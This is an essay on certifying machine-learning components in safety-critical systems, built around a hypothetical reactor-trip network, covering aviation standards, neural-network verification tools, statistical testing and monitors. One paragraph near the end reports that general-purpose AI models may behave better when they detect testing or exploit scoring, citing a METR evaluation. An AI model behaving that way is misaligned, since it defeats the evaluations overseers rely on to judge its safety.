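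Tool qualification, which means showing that a tool such as a compiler is reliable enough for its job, still applies in part to machine learning. Checkers can compare a compiler's output with the source code, but a trained network has no source code to compare it with. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training tools and concentrate on the frozen network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must qualify the training environment only if they want credit for it. This is sensible, because even a perfect training program would produce a faulty network if the data contained no fast pressure rises.

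Moving a trained network from the training computer to the plant computer requires a separate check. The plant computer may store each number with fewer digits to save time, which could change a score of 0.503 to 0.497. If the threshold for a shutdown is 0.5, the system would then fail to trigger one. EASA expects applicants to show that such conversions do not degrade the network's behaviour.

The requirement to control changes still applies in full, and it matters more for machine learning than for conventional programs. After a small correction to a conventional program, earlier tests occasionally still count. But retraining the network with a few extra examples can alter nearly all of its 9,409 numbers and change its answer to any input. The supplier should therefore treat each retrained network as a new product.

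### What takes their place

The conventional requirements cover the program but not what the network has learned, so developers and regulators have turned to the data and the training. The reactor supplier might have to provide the following (the figures are invented).

| Requirement | Example for the reactor network |
|---|---|
| A stated operating domain | Reactor power between 20 and 100 per cent, the present fuel design, and no more than two failed sensors |
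| Data requirements | At least 500 examples of every fault on the plant's list, including the fastest credible pressure rise |
| Data checks | A second engineer labels a sample again, and a program searches for near-copies shared between the training and test data |
| Training records | The version of the data, the settings, the random starting values, and every network the supplier trained and rejected |
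| Performance targets | No more than 1 missed shutdown in 10,000 demands, and no more than one false shutdown a year |

The performance targets need careful conversion, because machine learning developers usually report accuracy per example. Suppose the network is right 99.99 per cent of the time in normal operation. It makes ten decisions a second, so if its errors are evenly spread, it will shut the reactor down by mistake about every 17 minutes. To meet the target of one false shutdown a year, it could make only one error in about 315 million decisions.

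High average accuracy can also hide important failures. If fast pressure rises make up 1 demand in 100, a set of 10,000 fault examples in the proportions expected in the plant will contain 100 of them. A network that misses all 100 can still get 99 per cent of the faults right. Developers therefore have good reason to include extra examples of rare faults in the training data and to set a separate accuracy target for each type of fault.

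No data set can include every combination of inputs. Even if each of the 40 sensors could read only "high" or "low", there would be about a trillion combinations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA nevertheless expects the data to cover the valid values of the inputs. For the reactor network, the supplier could only argue that physics rules out most combinations and that the examples are close enough together to represent the rest, and both claims depend on knowledge of the plant.

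One advantage of data requirements over conventional ones is that a process engineer can use them to find weaknesses without understanding neural networks. For example, the engineer can ask for the fastest genuine pressure rise in the training data. If it is 1 bar a second and a burst valve could produce 5, the engineer has found a weakness. But this depends on someone thinking to ask, and the supplier who left fast rises out of the data did so because nobody had thought of them. A data check that uses the supplier's own list of faults will not find the omission.

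Inspectors also need to be careful with the word "validation". Ashmore and colleagues explain that machine learning developers use it for the checks they repeat during training to adjust its settings, not for an independent assessment of the system. A report that a network "passed validation" may therefore mean only that its developers stopped training once they were satisfied with the results.

### AMLAS applied to the reactor network

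*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), organises these requirements into a six-stage method. It is mainly for networks that developers train with labelled examples and then freeze. Each stage ends with a written argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template, and together the arguments form a safety case for the component. For the reactor network, the stages might go as follows.

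1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers start from the plant's hazards and give the component a requirement that would apply to any technology, such as signalling a shutdown within half a second of any listed fault. They also describe the rest of the system. If a conventional trip covers some of the same faults, they can ask less of the network.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates this into terms that developers can measure. For each type of fault, the score must pass 0.5 within five decisions in all but 1 case in 10,000, even if every sensor reads 1 per cent too high or too low. The team then validates this version against the original requirement and the plant.
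3. **Data management.** The developers specify, collect and check the examples, and keep the data for the final verification separate from the data used in training.
4. **Model learning.** They train the network, test it themselves, and record why they chose its size and settings.
5. **Model verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on data that the developers have never seen.
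6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the network on the plant computer, connect the real sensors and test the whole arrangement, including what happens when the readings leave the operating domain.

If the fifth stage shows that the network misses fast rises at low power, the team goes back to the data or the training, or reconsiders the requirements.

The second stage is the most valuable and the easiest to do badly. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. They translate this into a rule that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Developers can test that rule easily. But someone must also explain why a box that is 10 per cent too large is safe, which the network's test results cannot show. The reactor team would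 have the same difficulty justifying a sensor error of 1 per cent.

AMLAS also has a limit that seems important in light of the 737 MAX. It assumes that the requirement from the first stage is correct, records that assumption, and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. This division of work is reasonable, but if the plant's list of faults omits fast pressure rises, the team can complete all six stages properly and still produce a network that does not respond to such rises.

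AMLAS also does not set a pass mark. The acceptable level of risk is set outside AMLAS, and the templates show where a claim needs evidence but not how much is enough. A team could fill in every template with weak evidence. An inspector would at least find the weaknesses more easily, because AMLAS requires the team to state its assumptions and uncertainties at each stage, which a conventional compliance record often leaves out.

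### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's guidance includes many of the same activities but takes a different approach. It defines learning assurance as the planned work used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and small disturbances.

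Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA inserts a second V for data management, training and checks of the trained network, making a W. The conventional standards still apply to the system around the network and to the program that runs the network.

If the reactor supplier followed this process, it would first state the operating domain and set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of its data. After checking the data against these requirements, it would train the network and measure its performance on independent data. It would also have to quantify how much worse the network might perform on inputs it had never seen, a figure EASA calls a generalisation bound. Finally, it would keep enough records for an auditor to trace the installed network back to the training run and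 data that produced it.

The generalisation bound is the most ambitious part of what EASA requires applicants to show. MLEAP, an EASA research project, looked for practical ways to establish such bounds, show that data are representative and demonstrate robustness. EASA (2024) reported that the project had identified and assessed some methods and tools. EASA therefore set its objectives while researchers were still investigating how applicants could meet them. This is a legitimate way to direct research, but without an established method an inspector has little basis for deciding whether an applicant has met an objective.

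EASA also wants explanations that let engineers and auditors understand the network well enough to investigate its mistakes, and let users understand its output well enough to act on it. For the reactor network, a display might show that three temperature readings contributed most to a shutdown signal. This would help engineers afterwards, but operators would have no time to use it during a half-second response. If nobody can fully understand a network, EASA expects additional safety measures.

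The reactor network falls outside EASA's early guidance for two reasons. First, Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications in which no machine learning part has software level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. A missed reactor shutdown would clearly be such a failure, and EASA does not allow a lower level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system. Second, the guidance covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but the trip must act before an operator could intervene.

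### Standards and rules in late 2026

The nearest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, are preparing one text under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee first listed the ways existing standards did not fit machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a companion report on how to apply it to particular cases.

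The draft requires a hazard assessment first. If the assessment gives the component a level above C, the supplier may not use the standard. Otherwise, the supplier treats the network and its data processing as one unit and meets objectives for its requirements, data, design, validation and verification. The supplier then makes sure that implementation will preserve the trained network's performance, and implements the unit under the ordinary software and hardware standards. The first edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, and it leaves out information security and human factors.

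The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and acceptance of some error, without reconciling the two views. A network with an accepted error rate will sometimes be wrong, so "correct" can only mean that it is wrong no more often than the target allows. Meeting the standard would therefore mean something different from meeting DO-178C, where a known departure from the requirements is a defect.

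EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal for applying the European Union's AI Act in aviation, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA proposed a third issue of its guidance, which would extend it to more advanced automation and systems that learn by trial and error. The reactor network would fit that wider scope better, but this alone would not show that the network is safe.

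Outside aviation, the most general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those where existing safety standards are enough, those where other known methods can fill the gaps, and those where no adequate methods exist. The program that runs the reactor network would probably belong in the first class. The supplier would have to argue that the trained numbers belong in the second, and a sceptical inspector might put them in the third.

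Its successor, TS 22440, is to contain actual requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as covering properties, risks, processes, techniques and system designs, for use with existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance with a similar scope. The third part will contain examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

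Two further documents apply to road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in vehicles and supplements the industry's standards for equipment faults and for systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control of the data throughout their life, a safety argument and monitoring after sale. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, covers complete autonomous products such as driverless cars. The manufacturer must produce a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, have it independently assessed and update it with experience on the road. UL 4600 does not prescribe a failure rate or a particular design.

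A reactor supplier could use parts of all these documents, but none would entitle it to claim 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The aviation draft excludes the most critical functions, and under the other documents the supplier would still have to justify the figure itself.

### Whether a standard is premature

Good standards usually record what engineers have learned from building many systems. Very few safety-critical systems with machine learning components have been certified, so critics can fairly question how much experience the standards for them reflect. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The FAA agreed a way to certify it at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Pilots can ignore the advice, and engineers can compare the network with the existing algorithm it replaces. This is a useful first case, but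 it provides little evidence about how to certify machine learning for a function as critical as shutting down a nuclear reactor.

The documents also draw on one another. The ED-324 committee considered AMLAS and UL 4600 and uses EASA's ideas of learning assurance and the W-shaped process. When several standards recommend separate verification data, a supplier should not treat their agreement as independent evidence that the practice is sufficient.

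Supporters can reply that conventional software standards also came before much of the evidence. The first edition of DO-178 appeared in the early 1980s, before any airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls entered service. IEC 880 dates from 1986, and five years later British inspectors were still deciding how far to trust the software at Sizewell B. Terrier similarly points out that prominent computer scientists wrote in 1979 that program verification was bound to fail, yet certification processes in aviation, railways and nuclear power now recommend mathematical proofs of programs. He thinks doubts about applying such methods to AI may prove equally short-lived.

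The history shows that waiting for complete evidence would have been a mistake, because engineers needed common rules to build comparable systems and learn from them. It would also be unfair to demand statistical proof that a machine learning standard reduces accidents, since nobody has managed to provide this for conventional standards either.

But many of the rules in the early standards worked for reasons that anyone could check. A limit on repetitions guarantees that a loop ends, whereas a network given 500 examples of a fault may still miss the next one. When the rules were not enough, people could also read the program. At Sizewell B, the assessors spent much of their 250 person-years examining the code. A team that doubts the reactor network has no such text to examine, so a gap in the process standard is more serious.

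Developers have plenty of experience of how networks go wrong in less critical uses. Wrong labels, missing conditions and copies of training examples in the test data are well-known problems, and a standard that makes suppliers look for them is already worth having. But nobody has experience showing that a supplier who avoids these problems will reach a very low failure rate. The existing drafts are therefore right to begin with less critical functions, although years of good altitude advice would provide little evidence about a network that must recognise a fault that may occur once in ten years.

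Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process and wants more attention paid to the network that will fly. This is a sensible response to the lack of experience. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that network and show that it meets them. These properties include its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain. For the reactor network, testing the last property would mean feeding it pressure rises faster than any in the training data and checking whether it signals a shutdown.

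## Independent checking and testing of machine learning components

The FAA wants the finished network to be examined, which is difficult for a team used to reading code. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR left several questions about this open, including which tools could provide a "searching analysis" of a network and how anyone can check a specification that exists only in the training data.

Most of the usual checks have a counterpart, although some counterparts are much weaker than the originals.

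| Check on the conventional trip | Nearest counterpart for the reactor network | What the counterpart can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the code | Formal verification, which proves that the network gives the required answer for every input in a stated region | Errors outside the region, or a wrong idea of the required answer |
| Comparison of machine code with source code | Comparison of the installed network with the trained one | Errors the network learned in training |
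| Review of the specification | Independent review of the training data and labels | Conditions that the reviewers also overlook |
| Stress and negative tests | Search for small changes in the readings that reverse the answer, and tests outside the operating domain | Failures that the search does not reach |
| Statistical testing | Random, representative demands, with a count of the errors | A wrong operational profile or test oracle |

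### How a tool proves something about a network

A verification tool needs a property, which pairs a region of inputs with the answer the network must give for every input in that region. For the reactor network, one property might be that the score exceeds 0.5 whenever the latest pressure is between 160 and 200 bar, for any values of the other 79 numbers within the operating domain.

A toy network shows how the proof works. It has one input, x, between 0 and 2. Neuron A outputs x. Neuron B outputs x − 1, or zero if that is negative. The score is 1 + A − B, and it must stay above 0.5.

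1. Over the whole region, A lies between 0 and 2 and B lies between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove the property.
2. The tool splits the region at x = 1. In the lower half, A is at least 0 and B is exactly 0, so the score is at least 1.
3. In the upper half, A is at least 1 and B is at most 1, so the score is again at least 1.

The property therefore holds for every value of x, which testing could not show because there are infinitely many values. Step 1 was too pessimistic because it combined the lowest value of A, at x = 0, with the highest value of B, at x = 2. Real tools calculate tighter bounds and may split a region thousands of times. They prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

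This method could reveal that the reactor network ignores pressure jumps, even if nobody suspected it. The region includes cases where the pressure was 150 bar a second ago and is 165 bar now, so the tool could return one as a counterexample. Someone would then have to decide whether such a reading means a broken sensor or a real fault. But if the property already exempted sudden jumps, the tool could prove that the network satisfies it, just as an analyst could prove that the conventional program matched its faulty specification.

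Properties like this one also cover only the part of the job that engineers could have programmed. Analysts usually settle for local robustness when dealing with the combinations of small changes that nobody can write down. This means taking an example with a known answer and proving that the answer stays the same if each reading changes by up to, say, 1 per cent of its range.

Such proofs cover very few of the possible inputs. Suppose the 80 readings vary in only ten independent ways. A box that extends 1 per cent of the range in each direction from an example spans 2 per cent of the range in each of the ten, so it contains 0.02¹⁰ of the possibilities, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. Proofs around 100,000 examples would cover about a trillionth of the total. They would cover a larger share of real demands, which cluster together, but the supplier could not claim to have verified the network for every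 possible input.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked thirteen. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Its results on five sets of questions show how much its success depends on the network and the question.

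| Network | Size | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 128 hidden neurons, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
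| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The sentence filter is the closest match to the reactor network, which has 128 neurons in its two hidden layers. For each of 1,080 questions, the tool had 20 seconds to determine whether the filter would put every point in a box around one sentence and its rewordings in the same class. It settled all of them, so the reactor network's size should not be an obstacle to checking properties with narrow regions.

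There is less evidence about wide regions. One set of 12 questions was about whether safety conditions held across the entire range of states of some small control systems. Three tools answered all 12, but the networks involved had two to six inputs, compared with 80 for the reactor network.

When the tool reaches a definite answer, it often shows that the property does not hold. It found counterexamples to 61 per cent of the sentence filter's properties, although the developers had trained the filter to resist rewording. The counterexamples are still useful because each one is a specific input that engineers can run and investigate.

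A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers with a tiny fraction as many. One reason is that some of the VGGNet16 problems involve changing only a single pixel. A proof that such a change cannot alter the classification is of little help in judging how the network performs in fog.

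Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran 10,000 robustness checks on each, allowing 1,000 seconds per check. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. One classifier correctly classified 85 per cent of ordinary test images, but the tool could prove for only 60 per cent that the answer would stay correct under tiny changes. For a reactor trip, easier verification would not justify using a network that misses more faults.

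### Whether to believe a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check, and the organisers usually discover a false one only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

This matters because the tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, including cases where a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. The newcomer Agate had 955, and its developer blamed a late bug for its invalid counterexamples. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be right, but the designers of that test had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time could still get full marks.

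Planting faults tests the tools better, and an independent team might do the same to find out how well its checks work on ordinary software. One set of 60 questions includes properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect result. PyRAT, which came third overall, found only seven, and CORA found none, but neither gave an incorrect answer in this set. A dutyholder could therefore still trust their proofs more than their searches, but an inspector should never treat a failure to find a counterexample as proof that none exists.

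Running two tools provides some protection if they differ. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that answered 1,551 questions, uses a software library from the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could affect both tools. Vibecheck finished second without an incorrect result, but its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so a dutyholder would struggle to show production excellence for it. The dutyholder could still reasonably use it to look for mistakes in another tool's results.

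Ideally, each tool would output a proof that a small, separate program could check. Assessors would then need to trust only the checker. The organisers describe this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### From the trained network to the plant computer

An independent team can easily check that the supplier installed the right network by reading its 9,409 numbers back from the plant computer and comparing them with the trained version. This would reveal a corrupted value or an older version of the network.

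It is harder to show that both computers do the same arithmetic. In single precision, a common way of storing numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. With more digits, or with the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and computers that work in parallel may add them in a different order each time.

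Existing tools verify an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, but the plant computer rounds its calculations. Even a tool that allows for its own rounding errors may not allow for those of the plant computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a correct proof about the trained network therefore need not hold for the installed one.

The competition had a similar problem because its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin. One tool could in principle get credit for proving a property and another for disproving it. In 2026 the organisers required counterexample inputs to meet the conditions exactly and ran every network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample very close to the boundary may still work on one computer and fail on another.

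For the reactor network, this problem looks manageable. The supplier can use one simple processor that always adds in the same order. It can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits. If engineers show that the installed network's score can never differ from the ideal score by more than 0.01, the team can ensure that the installed score exceeds 0.5 by proving that the ideal score exceeds 0.51. Establishing such a limit is much harder for a large network spread over many parallel processors.

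### Independent review of the data

Reviewing the data is the nearest equivalent to questioning the rate limit in the conventional trip's specification. An outside team can check the labels on a random sample of examples. If it finds no wrong labels in a sample of 300, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 are wrong. That may not be good enough, because if fast pressure rises make up 1 in 1,000 examples and all of them are mislabelled, the sample will probably contain none of them.

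The outside team should look for faults that have no examples in the training data, since checking labels cannot reveal them. To do this, it should list possible faults from the plant's design and operating history before it sees the supplier's list. Any fault on only one list needs an explanation. The team should also produce its own test data, preferably with a different simulator and with recordings from real plants. If both teams use the same simulator, a mistake in how it models a burst valve will affect the training data, the tests and the expected answers.

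The team can then add the equivalent of a negative test, such as freezing one sensor's reading, disconnecting three sensors when the operating domain allows for only two failures, or raising the pressure faster than in any training example. The usual stress test would reveal much less, because the network performs the same calculation for every decision.

### What ten errors in 10,000 tests establish

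Suppose the outside team runs the frozen network on 10,000 independent, representative demands and it misses ten. The observed error rate is 1 in 1,000, but the team may have been lucky. The 99 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which ten or fewer errors would occur only 1 time in 100. This extends the reasoning behind the formula for failure-free tests. If m is the average number of errors expected in 10,000 demands, the chance of ten or fewer is very nearly

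e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m¹⁰/10!).

This falls to 1 per cent when m is about 20.1. The bound is therefore 20.1 / 10,000, or about 2 in 1,000, which supports a claim of 1 in 100. But if the network keeps making errors at this rate, no amount of testing will support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

The calculation works for a network as it does for a program if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are especially easy to violate with machine learning.

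**Similar tests.** Suppose the 10,000 demands are 100 simulated faults with 100 slight variations of each, and all ten errors come from one fault. In the worst case, the team has only 100 independent tests and one failure. The upper bound is then about 65 in 1,000, more than thirty times higher. Testers make the same mistake if they count each of the network's ten decisions a second as a separate demand.

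**A changed environment.** Suppose fast pressure rises made up 1 in 1,000 of the test demands, and the network missed all ten of them but no other demands. If the plant then installs faster valves and fast rises become 1 demand in 50, the unchanged network will miss 20 demands in 1,000, which is ten times the upper bound.

**Retraining.** Suppose the supplier adds the ten missed demands to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the 10,000 tests without an error. The team cannot claim the bound of about 0.5 in 1,000 that the formula for failure-free tests would give, because the supplier has trained the new network on ten of the tests. The retrained network is a new product, so the team needs 10,000 new demands to test it.

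Choosing the network with the best test result can also make the error rate look lower than it is. If the supplier trains 20 networks that all have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 3 in 4 chance that at least one will make five or fewer errors in 10,000 tests. If the supplier submits that network, its error rate will appear to be half the true rate or less. The outside team should therefore keep its test data secret and use them only on the final network.

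### Dividing up the input space

Testing estimates how often the network fails on typical demands, while a robustness check looks for any failure near one example. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine the two in a four-step model that estimates the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input.

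1. Divide the input space into cells so small that a single answer is right throughout each cell.
2. Use the operational profile to estimate the chance that the next input will fall in each cell.
3. Estimate what fraction of each cell the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

This is the formula for a program's pfd with cells in place of individual demands. For a simple illustration with invented figures, suppose groups of cells that contain 99 per cent of demands have an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The remaining 1 per cent contain fast pressure rises, and the network gets half of those wrong. The total is

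0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = about 5 in 1,000.

Almost all of it comes from the fast rises, so the calculation also shows the supplier where to improve the network.

Dong and colleagues think a yes-or-no answer about robustness is of limited use, because hardly any network withstands every possible change to every input and engineers can accept a small enough risk. They therefore measure the fraction of each cell that the network gets wrong. This makes sense for random sensor noise, but less so for a camera that a vandal can interfere with, because the vandal will look for the worst case.

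The first step suits images better than reactor readings. A tiny change does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so all the inputs in a small cell around a picture have the same right answer. But if the reactor must shut down above 160 bar, pressures of 159.9 and 160.1 bar need different answers. The supplier could define a narrow band in which either answer is acceptable, and a process engineer would have to approve it.

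The number of cells is a bigger difficulty, because dividing each of the 80 readings into ten ranges would create 10⁸⁰ of them. Assessors can examine only a sample and must estimate the profile for the rest. The researchers tried their methods on artificial and benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles, a real ground vehicle and a healthcare application, which shows that engineers can use the approach outside a toy example. But confirming an estimate near 1 in 10,000 would still take tens of thousands of independent demands.

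Later work has extended probabilistic robustness to much larger models. *ProTIP* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to systems that generate images from text. The paper assesses how small random changes to a given prompt affect the image, but does not address how often users will enter each prompt.

Combining cells with formal proofs would be the most useful development for the reactor network. Suppose analysts prove that the network is correct throughout a region containing 90 per cent of demands. To support a claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands overall, testers then need to show only that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the remaining demands. This takes 4,603 failure-free tests instead of 46,050. The reduction depends on evidence about the plant to support the 90 per cent figure, and on proofs that cover far more than tiny boxes around examples.

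### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest body of experience with machine learning in a safety-critical role. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula for failure-free operation gives

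3 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover enough miles to demonstrate safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

Companies instead began carrying passengers and collected the evidence in service. In a study by the driverless taxi company Waymo, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury. The company's own figures to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

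On the roads where Waymo operated, its cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Injury crashes are common enough for the distances they drove to give a clear result. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo did the analysis and people do not report every minor crash to the police, but neither problem seems likely to explain such a large difference.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and they would have a 1 in 4 chance of causing none. Analysts also have to decide whether to count deaths in crashes that a Waymo car was involved in but did nothing to cause. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died.

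Two of the problems with the 10,000 tests also apply here. Waymo updated its software during those miles, so the total combines the records of many versions, and the latest may be better or worse than the average. The company also chose where to drive, and years of driving in Phoenix would reveal little about how the cars handle snow.

Good average performance can also hide a dangerous response to a rare event. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped, but then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Few test programmes would have included that sequence of events.

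These figures describe whole vehicles, whose neural networks work alongside maps, conventional software, several kinds of sensor and remote staff, so they do not give the failure probability of any one network. A reactor supplier cannot use the same method, because a plant that needs its reactor trip once in ten years will never accumulate comparable experience.

### Can anyone quantify the failure probability?

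FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use* quotes a joint paper by the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators as saying that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Ten errors in 10,000 suitable tests give an upper bound of 2 in 1,000 on the failure probability, and the model by Dong and colleagues is a published method for quantifying it. ONR already recommends statistical testing for conventional protection software, and the formula does not depend on whether a person wrote the program.

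The regulators' position is much easier to defend if they mean that no method gives the confidence they need for a demanding nuclear claim. A formal proof does not provide a probability without an operational profile. Testing and the cell-based model both depend on the profile and on correct answers. Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the number of tests, but it requires more prior confidence in the network than any development process can yet justify.

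Conventional software has most of these problems too, but differences between simulated and real readings matter more for networks. Adelard's report for ONR illustrates how small pockets of error can lie between test cases. Random testing can account for such pockets, because they affect the result in proportion to how often demands fall in them, but only if the simulated readings closely match the real ones. If real sensors are slightly noisier than simulated ones, a conventional program that compares pressure with 160 bar will probably respond in the same way, but the extra noise could push real demands on a network into pockets that the tests never reached.

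Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the simulator is misleading in this way and that the network therefore fails on 1 in 10 real demands. This possibility alone adds 2 in 1,000 to the expected pfd, which is twenty times a claim of 1 in 10,000 but only a fifth of a claim of 1 in 100. A dutyholder with a small, frozen network, independent test data and recordings from real plants might therefore be able to justify a claim of 1 in 100. The regulators' guidance would be more useful if they explained which modest claims they might accept and what evidence they would want.

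Their statement comes closest to literally true for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Every calculation above assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in service, and that the scoring correctly identifies failures. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in service, so its test results may not show how it behaves there. A model that exploits the scoring can pass without doing the task, and running more tests will only add more false passes. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, encountered the scoring problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. A reactor network with 9,409 fixed numbers is very unlikely to do either, which is a good reason to prefer a small, specialised network wherever someone has to estimate a failure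 rate.

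## Limiting how much safety depends on a machine learning component

A dutyholder that can justify a claim of only 1 in 100 for the reactor network may still be able to use it if something else prevents its mistakes from doing harm. Engineers can add a monitor, a simpler component that checks the network's output and can override it, and base the safety claim on the monitor. They then need the network to be useful, but they don't have to prove that it can protect the reactor.

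### The pressure trip as a monitor

The original pressure trip would make a good monitor once engineers have removed its wrong rate limit. They could run it on a separate computer from the network and let either computer cut the current to the magnets. The network may shut the reactor down early because several small changes suggest a fault. If the network does nothing and the pressure passes 160 bar, the trip still shuts the reactor down.

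The claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands now concerns only the trip. The trip's supplier can follow IEC 60880, an outside team can analyse the code and testers can run 46,050 simulated demands, just as they would if the plant had no network. Both parts of ESS.27 apply to the trip unchanged. The network's supplier can retrain the network without invalidating this evidence, provided the network cannot delay, block or alter the trip's action. This resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complex channel with a "possibly perfect" one, except that the dutyholder makes no reliability claim for the complex channel.

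The dutyholder may find it hard to keep claiming no safety credit for the network. Suppose it argues that the network will catch 99 pressure faults in 100 before they reach 160 bar. Demands on the trip would then fall from one in ten years to one in 1,000 years, and the calculated frequency of unprotected faults would fall from one in 100,000 years to one in 10 million. This argument brings an unproven claim about the network back into the safety case, and it assumes that the faults the network misses are no harder than others for the trip to handle. If the network counts as a safety-related system, ONR's limit on credit for such systems would cut the improvement from a hundredfold to about tenfold.

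A monitor also does not show that the network is worth having. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, points out that even a random number generator could be safe if its output stayed within safe limits. Because British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, the dutyholder must also show that the network is better than a conventional alternative.

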